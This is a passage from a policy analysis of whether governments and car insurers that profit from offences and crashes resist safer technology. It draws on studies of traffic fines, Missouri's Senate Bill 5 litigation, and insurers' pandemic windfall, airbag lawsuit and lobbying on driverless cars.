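Each figure is the change in the clearance rate, in percentage points, when fines rise by one percentage point of the revenue that a city raises itself. The commuting estimate is more than 30 times the published within-county estimate and is hard to believe as a general rule. It implies that if fines went from zero to 10% of that revenue, the clearance rate for violent crime would drop by 61 percentage points, to almost zero in many cities.

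An instrumental variable measures the effect only in places that respond to it, so some disagreement between methods is normal. A more likely problem is that commuting time affects clearance rates in other ways. For example, towns with long commutes may have fewer people at home to witness a burglary. Goldstein and colleagues checked that past crime and clearance rates don't predict commuting time, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

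The direction of the effect on violent crime is more believable than its size, partly because the within-county comparison showed the effect clearly only in cities of up to 28,010 people. These cities average 20 sworn officers, and the same officer may patrol a highway and investigate an assault. Bigger cities average 248 officers and have separate units for each job, so a push for tickets is less likely to pull detectives off cases. According to the Reason Foundation's review, Kelly and Kole studied forfeiture in agencies with more than 100 officers and found almost no effect on clearance.

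### When tickets for revenue make the roads safer

Tickets that a town writes to raise money can still save lives. Makowsky and Stratmann (2011) make the best case for this in *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, which again studies Massachusetts, using 21 months of records from more than 300 towns. Police write more tickets where there are more crashes, so a simple comparison of towns would wrongly suggest that tickets cause crashes.

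To estimate how tickets affect road safety, Makowsky and Stratmann studied increases in ticketing that were caused by budget trouble rather than dangerous roads. When a town asked its voters to lift the property tax limit, a sign that it was short of money, its police wrote more tickets. Crashes and injuries then fell. In the 2008 working paper, the estimated effect of tickets on crashes was nearly three times as large as in an ordinary comparison that allowed for fixed differences between towns and months. Tickets to drivers under 30 improved safety the most. Deaths also appeared to fall, but the evidence was less conclusive.

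The method is valid only if a town's money problems affect crashes through tickets alone. That might not hold if residents of a struggling town drive less, or if the town stops repairing its roads. Makowsky and Stratmann controlled for unemployment claims and road spending, which somewhat weakens the obvious versions of these objections. Speeding, seat-belt and failure-to-stop tickets made up 64% of the total, so it isn't surprising that more tickets would make people drive more carefully.

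Evidence from Canada supports the same conclusion and suggests that counting tickets can miss the effect of money entirely. *Fiscal Incentives in Law Enforcement* (Harvey 2020) uses a change in how Saskatchewan divided the fines from tickets that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police wrote in small towns. From 1999 the province directed and paid for traffic enforcement in these towns. It kept all the fine money from towns with fewer than 500 people in the 1996 census, but only 25% from towns of 500 or more. Towns just above and just below 500 should otherwise be similar, and no town could have adjusted its population to suit the rule, because the census came before the law.

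Towns just below the line, where the province kept all the fine revenue, had about four accidents a year, and towns just above it had about three more. Police wrote tickets at about the same rate on both sides. Harvey attributes this to police working harder where the province earned more, which made drivers there slow down. If police double the chance of catching each speeder and half of the speeders stop speeding, the number of tickets stays the same. Studies that count only tickets could therefore understate how hard police are trying to raise revenue.

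The province also seems to have been stricter about payment where it kept all the money. Drivers there had about 14 fewer days to pay than drivers above the cutoff, and 6% of fines were unpaid at the deadline, compared with 3% above it.

Nobody observed the patrols, so Harvey infers the extra effort from the accidents. The law covered only 119 towns, and even fewer had populations near 500. Harvey also can't tell whether the money made the smaller towns safer or drew patrols away from the larger ones. If officers only moved from one town to another, the public may have gained nothing overall. Harvey therefore calls the result a distortion of police work, while Makowsky and Stratmann emphasize the crashes that tickets prevent.

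A town that needs money has a reason to ticket more speeders, and ticketing them reduces speeding. Neither study supports the claim that a town dependent on speeding fines lets its roads stay dangerous. Revenue and safety start to conflict when something other than ticketing slows drivers down, because the town then has fewer speeders to fine.

### Fines that don't change behavior

A fine is most useful as income if people pay it and then offend again. New evidence from Australia suggests that many speeding fines work like this. Queensland raised its speeding fines sharply on July 1, 2022. It also raised the demerit points for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit. Drivers can lose their licence if they get 12 points within three years. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) compared drivers caught by fixed cameras in the 150 days before the change with those caught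 in the 150 days after.

For drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the fine rose from A$183 to A$431 and the demerit points from one to three. Their rate of reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. Gauriot and Wisniewska found no comparable effect in the other speed bands, where only the fine went up, even for drivers 31 to 40 km/h over, whose fine rose by A$435.

The improvement can't be attributed to the points alone, because the 11–12 km/h group also faced a bigger increase in the fine than the groups on either side of it. The increase in points also had a drawback, because more owners then named somebody else as the driver where a mobile camera might not show the driver's face, probably in some cases to protect their own licence.

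Other studies have found that fines can reduce speeding. Gauriot and Wisniewska cite a 2026 study by Kaila, which found that income-based fines strongly deter extreme speeders, and a 2021 study by Dušek and Traxler, which found that getting a ticket greatly reduced later speeding but a higher fine added little. The effect of a fine therefore seems to depend on who pays it and how heavily it burdens them.

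Demerit points bring in no revenue and reduce the number of people left to fine, so a government that depends on fines might favor higher fines over more points. Queensland doesn't show this, since it raised both for one group of drivers and said it aimed to eliminate serious injuries and deaths on the road. But a government that kept raising fines after learning that they didn't deter anyone would struggle to justify the increases on safety grounds.

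### Why more tickets are not resistance

The research makes it likely that money affects how police enforce the law, most of all in small places that keep what they collect. The Indiana and Saskatchewan studies are especially persuasive because they compare places with different rights to the money. But none of the studies measured whether a government had tried to block a technology that prevents offences.

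A town can write more tickets far more easily than it can keep safer cars off its roads. An officer needs nobody's permission to write a ticket instead of a warning, and a chief can ask for more tickets without a public vote. To block safer cars, the town would have to persuade a state legislature or a regulator.

The North Carolina and Indiana results suggest that if safer cars reduced speeding fines, police might write more tickets for other offences, such as expired registrations or parking.

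Police in Massachusetts could raise money and prevent crashes with the same ticket, so nobody had to choose between the two. Software that obeys the speed limit would make a town safer but take away its revenue from speeding tickets, and the Massachusetts results don't settle how the town would react.

State laws that cap or redirect fine revenue come closer to a direct test of resistance, because a town that wants to keep the money has to fight or evade them.

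## Reforms that cut fine revenue, and how governments responded

In March 2010 the finance director of Ferguson, Missouri, a city of about 21,000 people in St. Louis County, wrote to the police chief about a shortfall in sales tax. The director warned that collections would be hard to raise the next year "unless ticket writing ramps up significantly before the end of the year." The chief replied that he was looking at shift schedules that would put more officers on the street and increase traffic enforcement. The department soon moved to 12-hour shifts.

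After a Ferguson officer shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old, in August 2014, federal investigators went through the city's emails and found officials asking for more tickets and giving money as the reason. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015), fines and fees made up $1.38 million of the city's $11.07 million general fund in fiscal 2010, or 12.5%. For fiscal 2015, the city budgeted for $3.09 million out of $13.26 million, or 23%. Police issued nearly 50% more citations in the year to June 2014 than three years earlier, while charges for assault, stealing and drunk driving stayed about the same.

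The court that heard these cases was part of the police department, and its staff reported to the chief. In 2013 it issued more than 9,000 arrest warrants, many of them in cases that began with a parking ticket or a housing code violation. One woman got a $151 fine plus fees for parking illegally in 2007. By the end of 2014 she had spent six days in jail and paid $550, and she still owed $541. Like Brookside, Ferguson relied on its fines to add staff. When the caseload overwhelmed the court's clerks, the city manager asked the council to fund more of them and promised that higher revenue would more than cover the cost.

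The investigators chose Ferguson because of the shooting and the unrest that followed, so its fines need not have been unusual. *Brief of Respondents* (Schmitt, Sauer and Mayer, 2021), which sets out the state's side of a later lawsuit, reports that 27 other municipalities in the county got a larger share of their revenue from fines. That ranking comes from a 2014 survey by the nonprofit Better Together, and it doesn't show whether officials in those places wrote similar emails.

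### One cap for the state, a lower one for St. Louis County

Missouri had tried for twenty years to limit income from fines and court fees. Its first revenue cap, a legal limit on the share of a government's income that may come from these sources, was the Macks Creek Law of 1995. The law set the limit for traffic fines at 45%, and the legislature lowered it to 35% in 2009 and 30% in 2013. In December 2014 the attorney general sued 13 cities in St. Louis County under this law. According to Miller's *Enforcing Macks Creek Law*, the state accused only four of exceeding the cap. It accused the others of failing to report their figures or of accounting for them improperly.

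Senate Bill 5, which the governor signed on July 9, 2015, lowered the cap to 20% across Missouri and to 12.5% in St. Louis County. It also limited the combined fine and court costs for a minor traffic violation to $300 and stopped courts from jailing people merely because they hadn't paid. A city has to give any money above the cap to local schools. If it doesn't, it loses its court cases and its share of local sales taxes, and its residents vote on whether to dissolve it, according to the Missouri Senate's *SB 5* (2015). Ferguson withdrew 10,000 old warrants before the law took effect, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *After Ferguson, States Struggle to Crack Down on Court Debt* (2015).

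Suppose a town collects $400,000 in fines and $1 million from other sources. Fines are 28.6% of its revenue, which the old 30% cap allowed. Under the 20% cap, it can keep $280,000 of the fines and must give up the other $120,000. Under the 12.5% cap, it can keep $175,000.

The cap weakens the incentive to write tickets but doesn't remove it. Fines count as part of total revenue, so a town that has reached the 20% cap can still keep $2,000 of every additional $10,000 in fines. A town below the cap keeps all of it. For this reason, *Dismantling Policing for Profit*, a law review note on Missouri's reforms, argues that towns should send all their court revenue to a state education fund.

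St. Louis County's lower cap, 12.5% instead of 20%, meant that more municipalities would have to change. By Better Together's figures, 21 of the county's 90 municipalities got more than 20% of their revenue from fines, and 29 got more than 12.5%. Ferguson, whose conduct had prompted the law, ranked 28th, so it would have broken only the lower cap unless fines reached the 23% of revenue it had budgeted for 2015.

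### Why twelve municipalities sued

In August 2015, the mayors of Normandy and Cool Valley, two small cities near Ferguson, criticized the law on St. Louis Public Radio's podcast *Politically Speaking* (Rosenbaum, 2015). That November, their cities, ten others in the county, and two local taxpayers sued the state. Fines may have funded some of this resistance. The bill's sponsor, state senator Eric Schmitt, complained in The Missouri Times' *Parts of SB5 thrown out in Cole Co. court* that local officials had used the money they collected to hire lobbyists and an out-of-state attorney. Schmitt was not neutral, but one of the cities' lawyers did practice in Philadelphia.

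Their main complaint was unequal treatment. A city in St. Louis County had to stop at 12.5%, while one across the county line could go to 20%. The Missouri constitution forbids "special laws", which single out particular places when a general law would work. In *Brief of Appellants*, their lawyers Kuenzel and Pittinsky (2021) pointed out that 69 of the county's 90 municipalities were already below 20%, and 50 were below 10%. A uniform 20% cap would have constrained the other 21. They also argued that Missouri had long "embraced" and encouraged funding cities through traffic fines, since every version of the cap let a city raise a good deal of money this way.

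Schmitt, who by 2021 was attorney general, answered with figures from the same Better Together survey. St. Louis County's municipalities had 11% of Missouri's population but collected 34% of its municipal fines and fees, $45.1 million in 2013. The average municipal court there cost $223,149 to run and took in $711,506. Schmitt and his colleagues argued that splitting the county into 90 governments had also split up its shops, employers and property, leaving many of those governments with little to tax. That is a good reason to expect heavy reliance on fines in the county, and it supports the municipalities' claim that they had few other ways to raise money.

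The Associated Press (2015) reported that Northwoods, one of the twelve, got about 26% of its general fund from court fines and fees, and that its mayor expected the city to lose $400,000 a year. Charging for trash collection, which had been free, would bring in about $140,000, and he thought the city might still have to lay off workers. The mayor of Cool Valley said the law would make it harder to pay for new sidewalks.

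Northwoods was 13.5 percentage points above the county cap but only 6 points above the statewide one. If its losses shrank in proportion, removing the county cap would reduce them from $400,000 to about $180,000 a year. The lawsuit was therefore worth about $220,000 a year to this one small city, provided it could keep collecting fines at the old rate.

The municipalities also called parts of the law unfunded mandates, duties the state imposed without paying for them. The sums were small. A former police chief testified that the police accreditation the law required would cost Pagedale, one of the plaintiffs, $8,700 to apply for and $3,700 a year to keep. Normandy's mayor said its police already met the requirement.

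The cities' resentment at being lumped in with Ferguson was probably sincere, especially in places that had kept their fines low, but money was very likely part of the reason they sued. After they won, Cool Valley's mayor, Viola Murphy, told Lippmann, in *After state Supreme Court ruling, what's next for municipal reform in Missouri?*, that "the only thing we wanted was to be treated fairly." But the original suit also challenged the state's power to limit the fines a city could keep and the system for enforcing the cap, both of which applied across Missouri. At least three of the plaintiffs, Northwoods, Normandy and Moline Acres, also had a lot to lose. The last two were among the four cities that the attorney general had sued for exceeding the old 30% cap.

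### What the courts struck down

A trial judge sided with the municipalities in 2016, and the Supreme Court of Missouri largely agreed in *City of Normandy v. Greitens* on May 16, 2017. It held that the two provisions that applied only to St. Louis County, the 12.5% cap and a set of minimum standards for local government, were special laws. The state could have saved them by showing a "substantial justification" for treating the county differently, but it admitted that it had offered no evidence because it had believed the provisions were not special laws. The court rejected the claims about unfunded mandates, partly because the accreditation deadline was still four years away.

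In a 2019 case about a different law, the supreme court abandoned the test it had used against Senate Bill 5 and began requiring only a rational basis for laws that treated places differently. The state then asked the trial judge to lift the injunction against enforcing the county provisions, and he did so in December 2020. The supreme court reversed him in 2022, holding that a change in case law was not enough by itself to reopen a final judgment. It sent the case back for him to weigh what was fair, and he left the injunction in place.

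The Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously upheld that decision on April 15, 2025, in *City of Normandy v. Kehoe*. The judges stressed the importance of finality. They also noted that the state had asked only to lift the injunction and had never challenged the ruling that the provisions were unconstitutional, so there was no valid law left to enforce. They did not decide whether the provisions would meet the newer test, a question the legislature could raise by passing them again.

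| Part of Senate Bill 5 | Where it applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% revenue cap | All of Missouri | Survives |
| 12.5% revenue cap | St. Louis County | Void as a special law |
| Minimum standards, including accredited police | St. Louis County | Void as a special law |
| Limits on fines and on jail for nonpayment | All of Missouri | Survived the lawsuit |
| Sworn annual reports of fine revenue | All of Missouri | Survives |

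Stigler's theory suggests that small towns should lose when a state legislature turns its attention to them, and these towns did. They then went to court, where twelve small plaintiffs with a good constitutional argument don't need political weight, and recovered half of what they had lost. They were also somewhat lucky, because the 12.5% cap might have survived if the state had presented even modest evidence in 2016.

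### The revenue fell anyway

Despite the municipalities' victory, municipal court revenue in St. Louis County had fallen 78% from its 2014 level by 2019, according to Lippmann's *Municipal courts are less cash cow five years after Ferguson, problems remain*. If revenue in 2014 was $52 million, as reported in Southeast Missourian's *Cape sees drop in revenue from municipal court fines*, about $11 million was left. State court data show that municipal courts received about 966,000 cases in 2018, down from 1.6 million in 2014.

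The revenue cap can't explain most of this. The judge blocked the 12.5% cap in the year it was due to start, and more than three-quarters of the county's municipalities were already under 20%. The decline also began before Senate Bill 5 took effect. In the first seven months of 2015, traffic cases in the county's municipal courts fell 39% from a year earlier and the money they collected fell 38%, according to Muleskinner's *Traffic enforcement, court revenue down in St. Louis County* (2015). In Ferguson, cases fell 81% and revenue fell 58%.

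Publicity and lawsuits probably did at least as much as the cap to reduce fine revenue, though no one has separated their effects. The Justice Department had published its findings on Ferguson that March, and the state supreme court had then put an appeals judge in charge of the city's cases for about three months. ArchCity Defenders, a legal advocacy group, filed class actions that eventually cost cities in the area more than $8 million in damages and made them forgive $5.5 million in debt. The supreme court also made clear that city officials could not oversee municipal courts. Once courts could no longer jail people for failing to pay, some drivers presumably stopped paying.

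Fine revenue also fell in places that depended little on it. In Cape Girardeau, more than 100 miles south of St. Louis, fines and court fees brought in over $1 million in fiscal 2012. Revenue then dropped considerably as police wrote fewer tickets, and the city expected municipal court revenue to supply only 2.7% of its general fund in fiscal 2017.

*Fines and Fees in Flux* (2024) compared sentences for municipal violations in St. Louis before and after the reform, and found that the average fine for white defendants rose. Fees for Black defendants fell, but the racial gap in the total owed remained. The higher fines per case are consistent with courts trying to make up for revenue lost from having fewer cases. But the average could also have risen only because police stopped writing the most trivial tickets, even if judges treated each offence as they had before.

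Some governments looked for ways around the rules. In *Auditor Galloway statement on Supreme Court's municipal court reform decision* (2017), Missouri State Auditor Nicole Galloway complained that her audits had too often found "blatant disregard for financial reporting requirements." St. Ann, a city near the St. Louis airport, had used a highway speed trap to help replace millions of dollars in lost sales tax. HuffPost reported that the new law affected the speed trap almost at once but had not changed city officials' attitudes.

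A cap is easier to evade when it covers only some kinds of fine. As passed, Senate Bill 5 mainly covered minor traffic violations, so a city could have fined people more for ordinance violations instead. Ferguson already charged as much as $102 for tall grass and weeds. The legislature closed most of this gap in 2016 by adding ordinance violations to the 20% cap, according to the Show-Me Institute, a Missouri think tank. Other states have left similar gaps open. Georgia's 35% cap covers only speeding tickets and Alabama's 10% cap covers only traffic citations, according to the Reason Foundation's *Recommendations for Reform*. Some governments in Texas have counted water and sewer income in their total revenue, which makes fines look like a smaller share. The foundation found no rigorous study of whether caps reduce fine revenue or mostly shift it around.

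### Governments that gave up the money quietly

St. Louis County's own government reacted very differently from Northwoods. Its police patrol the areas outside city limits, and traffic cases and revenue at the county's court both fell 70% in the first seven months of 2015. A police spokesman said the trend was "not alarming" because the number of citations was not a priority. The county had about a million people and presumably far more to tax than Northwoods, so it had less reason to worry about the lost revenue.

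In 2019 the city council of De Soto, south of St. Louis, voted to hand its municipal court over to the state court system. Neighboring Festus had made the same decision that June, and 91 Missouri towns had done so in total, Leader Publications reported. Cities with their own courts usually collect much more in fines than similar cities without them, so these towns may have given up useful income. But some of the courts may have cost more than they earned by then, because Senate Bill 5 had limited what they could charge and new state standards required longer opening hours and, in many places, an extra clerk.

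Few people outside Jefferson County would have heard about De Soto's vote, but the Normandy case went to the state supreme court three times. Anyone looking for examples of resistance will find the lawsuits first and probably overestimate how common resistance is. Cases like these can show that officials asked for revenue, that a town fought a reform, and what reasons it gave, but not how often a town in the same position does nothing.

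In St. Louis County, at least 17 municipalities above the 12.5% cap didn't join the twelve plaintiffs in the suit. One of them was Rock Hill, which got 18.65% of its revenue from fines by the state's figures. This count seems to give the theory little support, but it doesn't show whether those towns accepted the reform or were glad to let Normandy fight it. A ruling against the cap would benefit every municipality in the county, whether or not it had helped pay the lawyers. Olson's argument about large groups predicts this kind of free riding.

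Since 2017, at least 25 states have also repealed some of the fees they charge people who go through the courts (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026). Oklahoma eliminated six in 2025 after a study found that collecting them cost more than they brought in, and its governor, Kevin Stitt, called for an end to all criminal justice fees. A government has no financial reason to defend a fee that loses money, so Oklahoma's decision doesn't count against the theory. It does suggest that some revenue from failures is worth less than it looks in a budget. Counties in Texas and New Mexico collected only 59% of what their courts imposed between 2012 and 2018, and some spent more on collection than they received.

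Many of the repeals came when federal aid and record growth in tax revenue after the pandemic gave legislatures what Michael Mitchell of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities called "the fiscal space" to do without the fees. Tax revenue growth has since slowed, and some states are cutting property taxes again. A wave of property tax cuts in the 1970s and 1980s helped push local governments toward fines and fees in the first place.

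## Insurers: accounts, history and lobbying positions

Americans paid about $250 billion for private car insurance in 2020, according to CollisionWeek's *NAIC Reports Lower Auto Insurance Premiums Earned* (2021). That is roughly 30 times what their local governments collected in fines and forfeitures two years later. Car insurers have mostly supported safer technology even though their business depends on crashes, which suggests that earning money from failures is not enough to make an institution resist such technology. In 1983, they won a Supreme Court case against the federal government for dropping a rule that could have put airbags in new cars.

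An insurer depends on the risk of failure, since few people would buy insurance if crashes never happened. But each actual failure costs it money. Premiums aren't strictly revenue from failures, because the insurer collects them whether or not the customer crashes.

### Why an insurer gains from safety before it loses

An insurer sets its premiums to cover the claims it expects to pay (its losses), its own expenses and a profit. If expenses and profit are fixed shares of the premium, then:

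premium = expected losses ÷ (1 − expense share − profit share)

Suppose an insurer expects losses of $700 million, spends 25% of its premiums on expenses and aims for a profit of 5%. It needs $700 million ÷ 0.70, or $1 billion, in premiums. Now suppose safer cars cut its losses by 40%:

| | Before | Losses fall, prices stay the same | Prices and expenses adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $600 million |
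| Losses | $700 million | $420 million | $420 million |
| Expenses | $250 million | $250 million | $150 million |
| Profit | $50 million | $330 million | $30 million |

If prices take a year to adjust, the insurer makes an extra $280 million in that year and then $20 million a year less than before. The lower profits would take 14 years to cancel out the windfall.

Safer cars will probably spread more slowly than this. Suppose instead that losses fall by 5% a year, and the insurer bases each year's prices on the previous year's losses. Its profit rises to $85 million in the first year, then declines, but stays above the original $50 million for eleven years, by which time losses have fallen by 43%. The gain comes entirely from the delay in cutting prices. If competitors or regulators make the insurer cut prices as fast as losses fall, its profit shrinks by 5% a year from the start.

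The example leaves out investment income, which insurers earn on premiums until they pay the claims. That income would shrink too. The example also assumes that the insurer can cut its expenses by 40%, which would probably mean laying off many staff.

The most important assumption behind the 40% figure is that drivers will keep buying their own insurance. If the company that makes or runs a driverless car insures it instead, an insurer that sells to ordinary drivers could lose the whole premium, which makes this change a much bigger threat than crash prevention alone.

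### The windfall of 2020

Insurance claims fell suddenly during the pandemic because people stayed at home. In *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2021), the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators, reported that losses on private car liability insurance fell by 10 percentage points to 68.4% of premiums. Losses on physical damage insurance, which covers the customer's own car, fell by 8.1 points to 63.1%. Insurers earned $250 billion in premiums, only 0.39% less than in 2019.

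Profits rose much as the example predicts. Claims and expenses took 92.5% of personal car premiums in 2020, the best result in 25 years and more than six points better than the year before, according to the rating agency Fitch (*U.S. Personal Lines Insurer Normalizing Auto Results Neutral to Credit*, ProgramBusiness). Profit before investment income therefore rose from at most 1.5% of premiums to 7.5%, or roughly $19 billion.

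Insurers gave back some of the money in refunds and credits, with estimates ranging from roughly $11.5 billion, in a review by the data firm Verisk, to $13 billion. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Auto Insurers Reaped Nearly $30 Billion Pandemic Windfall Profit in 2020* (2021), two consumer groups argued that insurers should have returned $42 billion. They pointed out that insurers had paid out 67.4 cents of each premium dollar in claims from 2016 to 2019, but only 56.1 cents in 2020. Their $29 billion "windfall" is an estimate of overcharging that assumes 67.4 cents was the right amount.

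Companies handled the refunds differently. State Farm paid its customers dividends to offset what they had already paid for the spring of 2020, and filed for lower rates. GEICO offered 15% off to new customers and to existing ones when they renewed, but according to the consumer groups it refunded nothing for March, April or May. A renewal discount helps an insurer keep its customers, while a refund for past months mostly costs it money.

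Only California, Michigan, New Jersey and New Mexico required insurers to give drivers refunds in spring 2020. According to S&P Global (2021), California later concluded that many insurers had overcharged drivers between March and September 2020, and its insurance commissioner ordered three companies to pay more.

Two insurance trade associations argued against more refunds at a regulators' meeting in December 2021, which Ross (2021) covered for S&P Global. Dave Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) said that claims had started rising again in late 2020 and had offset the earlier gains. He asked whether regulators who wanted refunds after a good year would also let insurers bill customers in the middle of a policy after a bad one. Tony Cotto of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) said that anyone who wanted more rebates for 2020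 should also want drivers to pay extra for 2010 to 2019.

Snyder had a point about consistency. Insurers resisted giving up the windfall from fewer crashes, not the drop in crashes itself. But his argument also shows that if safer cars cut claims, insurers would probably want regulators to look at long-term trends, because insurers profit when premiums fall more slowly than claims.

The episode can't show what happens to insurers when claims stay low, because people went back to driving. Car insurance prices have since risen by nearly 60%, according to a Bankrate analysis cited in Dorn's NewsNation report *Self-driving cars* (2025).

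### Seat belts, airbags and State Farm

Insurers supported safer cars long before driverless cars appeared. *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026) describes how insurers joined consumer groups nearly four decades earlier to campaign for state seat-belt laws, when fewer than 15% of drivers wore belts. This is the industry's own account, but a court record documents its support for airbags.

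Federal regulators proposed in 1969 requiring new cars to have "passive restraints", which protect people without any action on their part. The two main kinds were airbags and seat belts that fasten automatically. Over the next twelve years, the government imposed the requirement, suspended it, imposed it again and rescinded it. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. For comparison, 46,300 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents in 1982.

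The 1977 version of the rule let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 the manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them. Occupants could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA decided that the rule might achieve very little for its cost of about $1 billion, and rescinded it.

State Farm and the National Association of Independent Insurers sued the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice White, that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. The Court reasoned that NHTSA still believed airbags worked, so if detachable belts were the problem, it should at least have considered requiring airbags. The Court added that the car industry had waged "the regulatory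 equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade.

The insurers' victory was incomplete because the court told NHTSA to reconsider but did not order it to require airbags. A new rule in 1984 phased in passive restraints over several years and still let manufacturers choose detachable belts, as a U.S. Department of Justice brief explains. State Farm challenged that rule too, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1987.

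This history fits poorly with the simple version of the theory. Insurers, whose business exists because people crash, went to court to make crashes less harmful. Carmakers fought the airbag even though they earned nothing from the injuries. They would have had to build it into every car and persuade buyers to pay for it, so the cost of prevention explains their resistance better than income from failures does.

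State Farm also had particular reasons to sue. It was big enough to recover its legal fees through lower claims, even though its competitors would benefit without paying, as Olson's reasoning about large stakes would predict. As a mutual insurer, it was owned by its policyholders, who would have gained from lower claims either as customers or as owners.

The airbag case is weaker evidence about driverless cars, because airbags made crashes less costly but left drivers needing insurance as much as before. State Farm could expect lower claims for a time, with no risk that carmakers would take its customers.

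Car insurers also fully fund IIHS, the institute that compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Its crash-test ratings help buyers choose safer cars and push manufacturers to improve their designs. Safer designs reduce claims for every insurer, and by sharing the institute's costs, insurers have avoided the free riding that Olson described.

### Whether insurance reduces losses

In *Outsourcing regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in many areas. They say an insurer that requires a cheap precaution saves on claims and can also lower its prices and take customers from its rivals. They add that lower prices enlarge the market, though this probably matters little for car insurance, which most drivers have to buy.

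Their shorter version for the Cato Institute gives the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so each buyer gets only part of the benefit. Insurers cover many of those other cars and often take 20% off the premium of a customer who installs Lojack.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, are more skeptical. Trout reviews both sides in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The skeptics cite insurers that failed to make their customers more careful, underpriced risk to win market share, or helped customers avoid liability by complying only on paper and hiding information. Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of this effect in car insurance. If so, some of insurers'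 safety work only offsets carelessness that insurance caused.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea that insurance makes AI firms safer, although it did not fund the article.

Most of this debate is about whether insurance reduces harm overall, and an insurer could fail to do that without opposing any safety measure. The more serious charge is that insurers sometimes deliberately increase risks to expand long-term demand for insurance. Trout attributes this argument to Avraham and Porat, writing in 2023. Other scholars dispute it.

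The way premiums are set gives some support to the charge that insurers benefit from crashes, since a 10% rise in losses eventually raises both premiums and profit by 10%. But an insurer that encouraged crashes would have to pay for them immediately and share the larger market with its competitors later. Encouraging crashes would make sense only if the whole industry took part. Car insurers do cooperate on safety, but they have done so to fund crash tests and lobby for airbags.

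Trout also finds that insurers work much harder to reduce losses for large commercial customers than for ordinary consumers. Inspecting one large company is cheaper than inspecting thousands of households, and the company can supply better information. Insurers might therefore have more influence over a robotaxi fleet than over human drivers, if the fleet's owner buys insurance from them.

### What insurers want from lawmakers

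Both trade associations say they support driverless cars. NAMIC, whose members write 53% of American car insurance, told a Senate committee in a February 2026 statement that the technology had "extraordinary" potential to reduce the number and severity of crashes. In July, APCIA told state lawmakers in *Insuring Autonomy* (2026) that insurers had an essential role in encouraging the technology's "safe and efficient introduction".

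Their support comes with conditions. Each has a plausible public benefit, and most would also help insurers keep their place in the market:

| What they ask for | Possible public benefit | Benefit to insurers |
|---|---|---|
| States keep control of insurance and liability (both) | States know their own roads and courts | Insurers keep a system they know |
| Insurers get access to vehicle data (both) | Investigators can find out what caused a crash | Insurers can set prices for cars that software drives |
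| Makers of driverless systems must carry separate insurance (APCIA) | Victims can count on being paid | A new kind of policy could replace some of the old ones |
| No blanket immunity for manufacturers (APCIA) | Manufacturers have a reason to prevent crashes | Insurers can recover money from manufacturers |
| No strict liability for owners or manufacturers (APCIA) | Owners and firms don't pay for crashes that weren't their fault | Insurers keep a system based on deciding who was at fault |

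Data matters so much to insurers because they now set prices largely by a driver's record of accidents and traffic offences, as Odom (2025) explains in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact*, an analysis for NAMIC. That record is of little use when software does the driving. The manufacturer has much better information, and if it kept that to itself, it could sell insurance with the car at a price no outside insurer could safely match.

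Some of the data NAMIC wants would also serve the public. NAMIC supports a bill that would make companies report their driverless mileage, any crash that injures another road user, and unplanned stops, including those that obstruct emergency services. Outsiders need the mileage to calculate a crash rate, and the companies that supply the figures also sell the rides.

Concern for safety and the defense of existing business diverge most clearly over strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm its product causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. Ben-Shahar and Logue say that this strengthens safety, because a manufacturer's insurer can inspect its designs and charge more for dangerous ones. Trout also favors clear and strict liability, partly because it leaves firms less room to save money through legal maneuvers instead of preventing harm. APCIA opposes it and prefers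 to adapt the present system, in which insurers investigate crashes and argue over fault.

APCIA's opposition to strict liability looks more like protecting a business than promoting safety, but the evidence is thin. APCIA stated its position in a single line on a slide, which rejected strict liability for owners and manufacturers together. It may object mainly to making owners pay, since they are its members' customers.

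Both associations also have an interest in keeping power with the states. A draft federal bill has a preemption clause that would displace state rules on driverless cars, and NAMIC worries that the clause is so broad it could extend to insurance requirements. APCIA was addressing the National Conference of Insurance Legislators, whose members could lose authority if Congress took over.

In these statements, neither association asked lawmakers to keep driverless cars off the road. NAMIC did oppose rushing them into use without proof that they are safe, and a successful campaign against preemption could slow their adoption by leaving companies with different rules in each state, which would count as resistance to part of a reform. But NAMIC's board adopted most of the same positions in March 2019, when driverless cars did not immediately threaten its members' income, and an insurer that only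 wanted to stop the technology would have little reason to support it in principle for seven years.

Insurers' lobbying positions probably reflect both self-interest and concern for safety. Fewer crashes would help them for years, so they give up little by supporting safer cars. They are less flexible about who sells the insurance, who holds the data and who decides which company pays.

### A smaller market, but not soon

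Insurers may also be calm about driverless cars because few forecasters expect the industry to lose much business in the next decade. In June 2025, Dorn reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that the cost of insurance would fall from about $0.50 a mile in 2025 to $0.23 in 2040. But the bank expected total car premiums to grow modestly for at least another 10 to 15 years, partly because newer cars cost more to repair.

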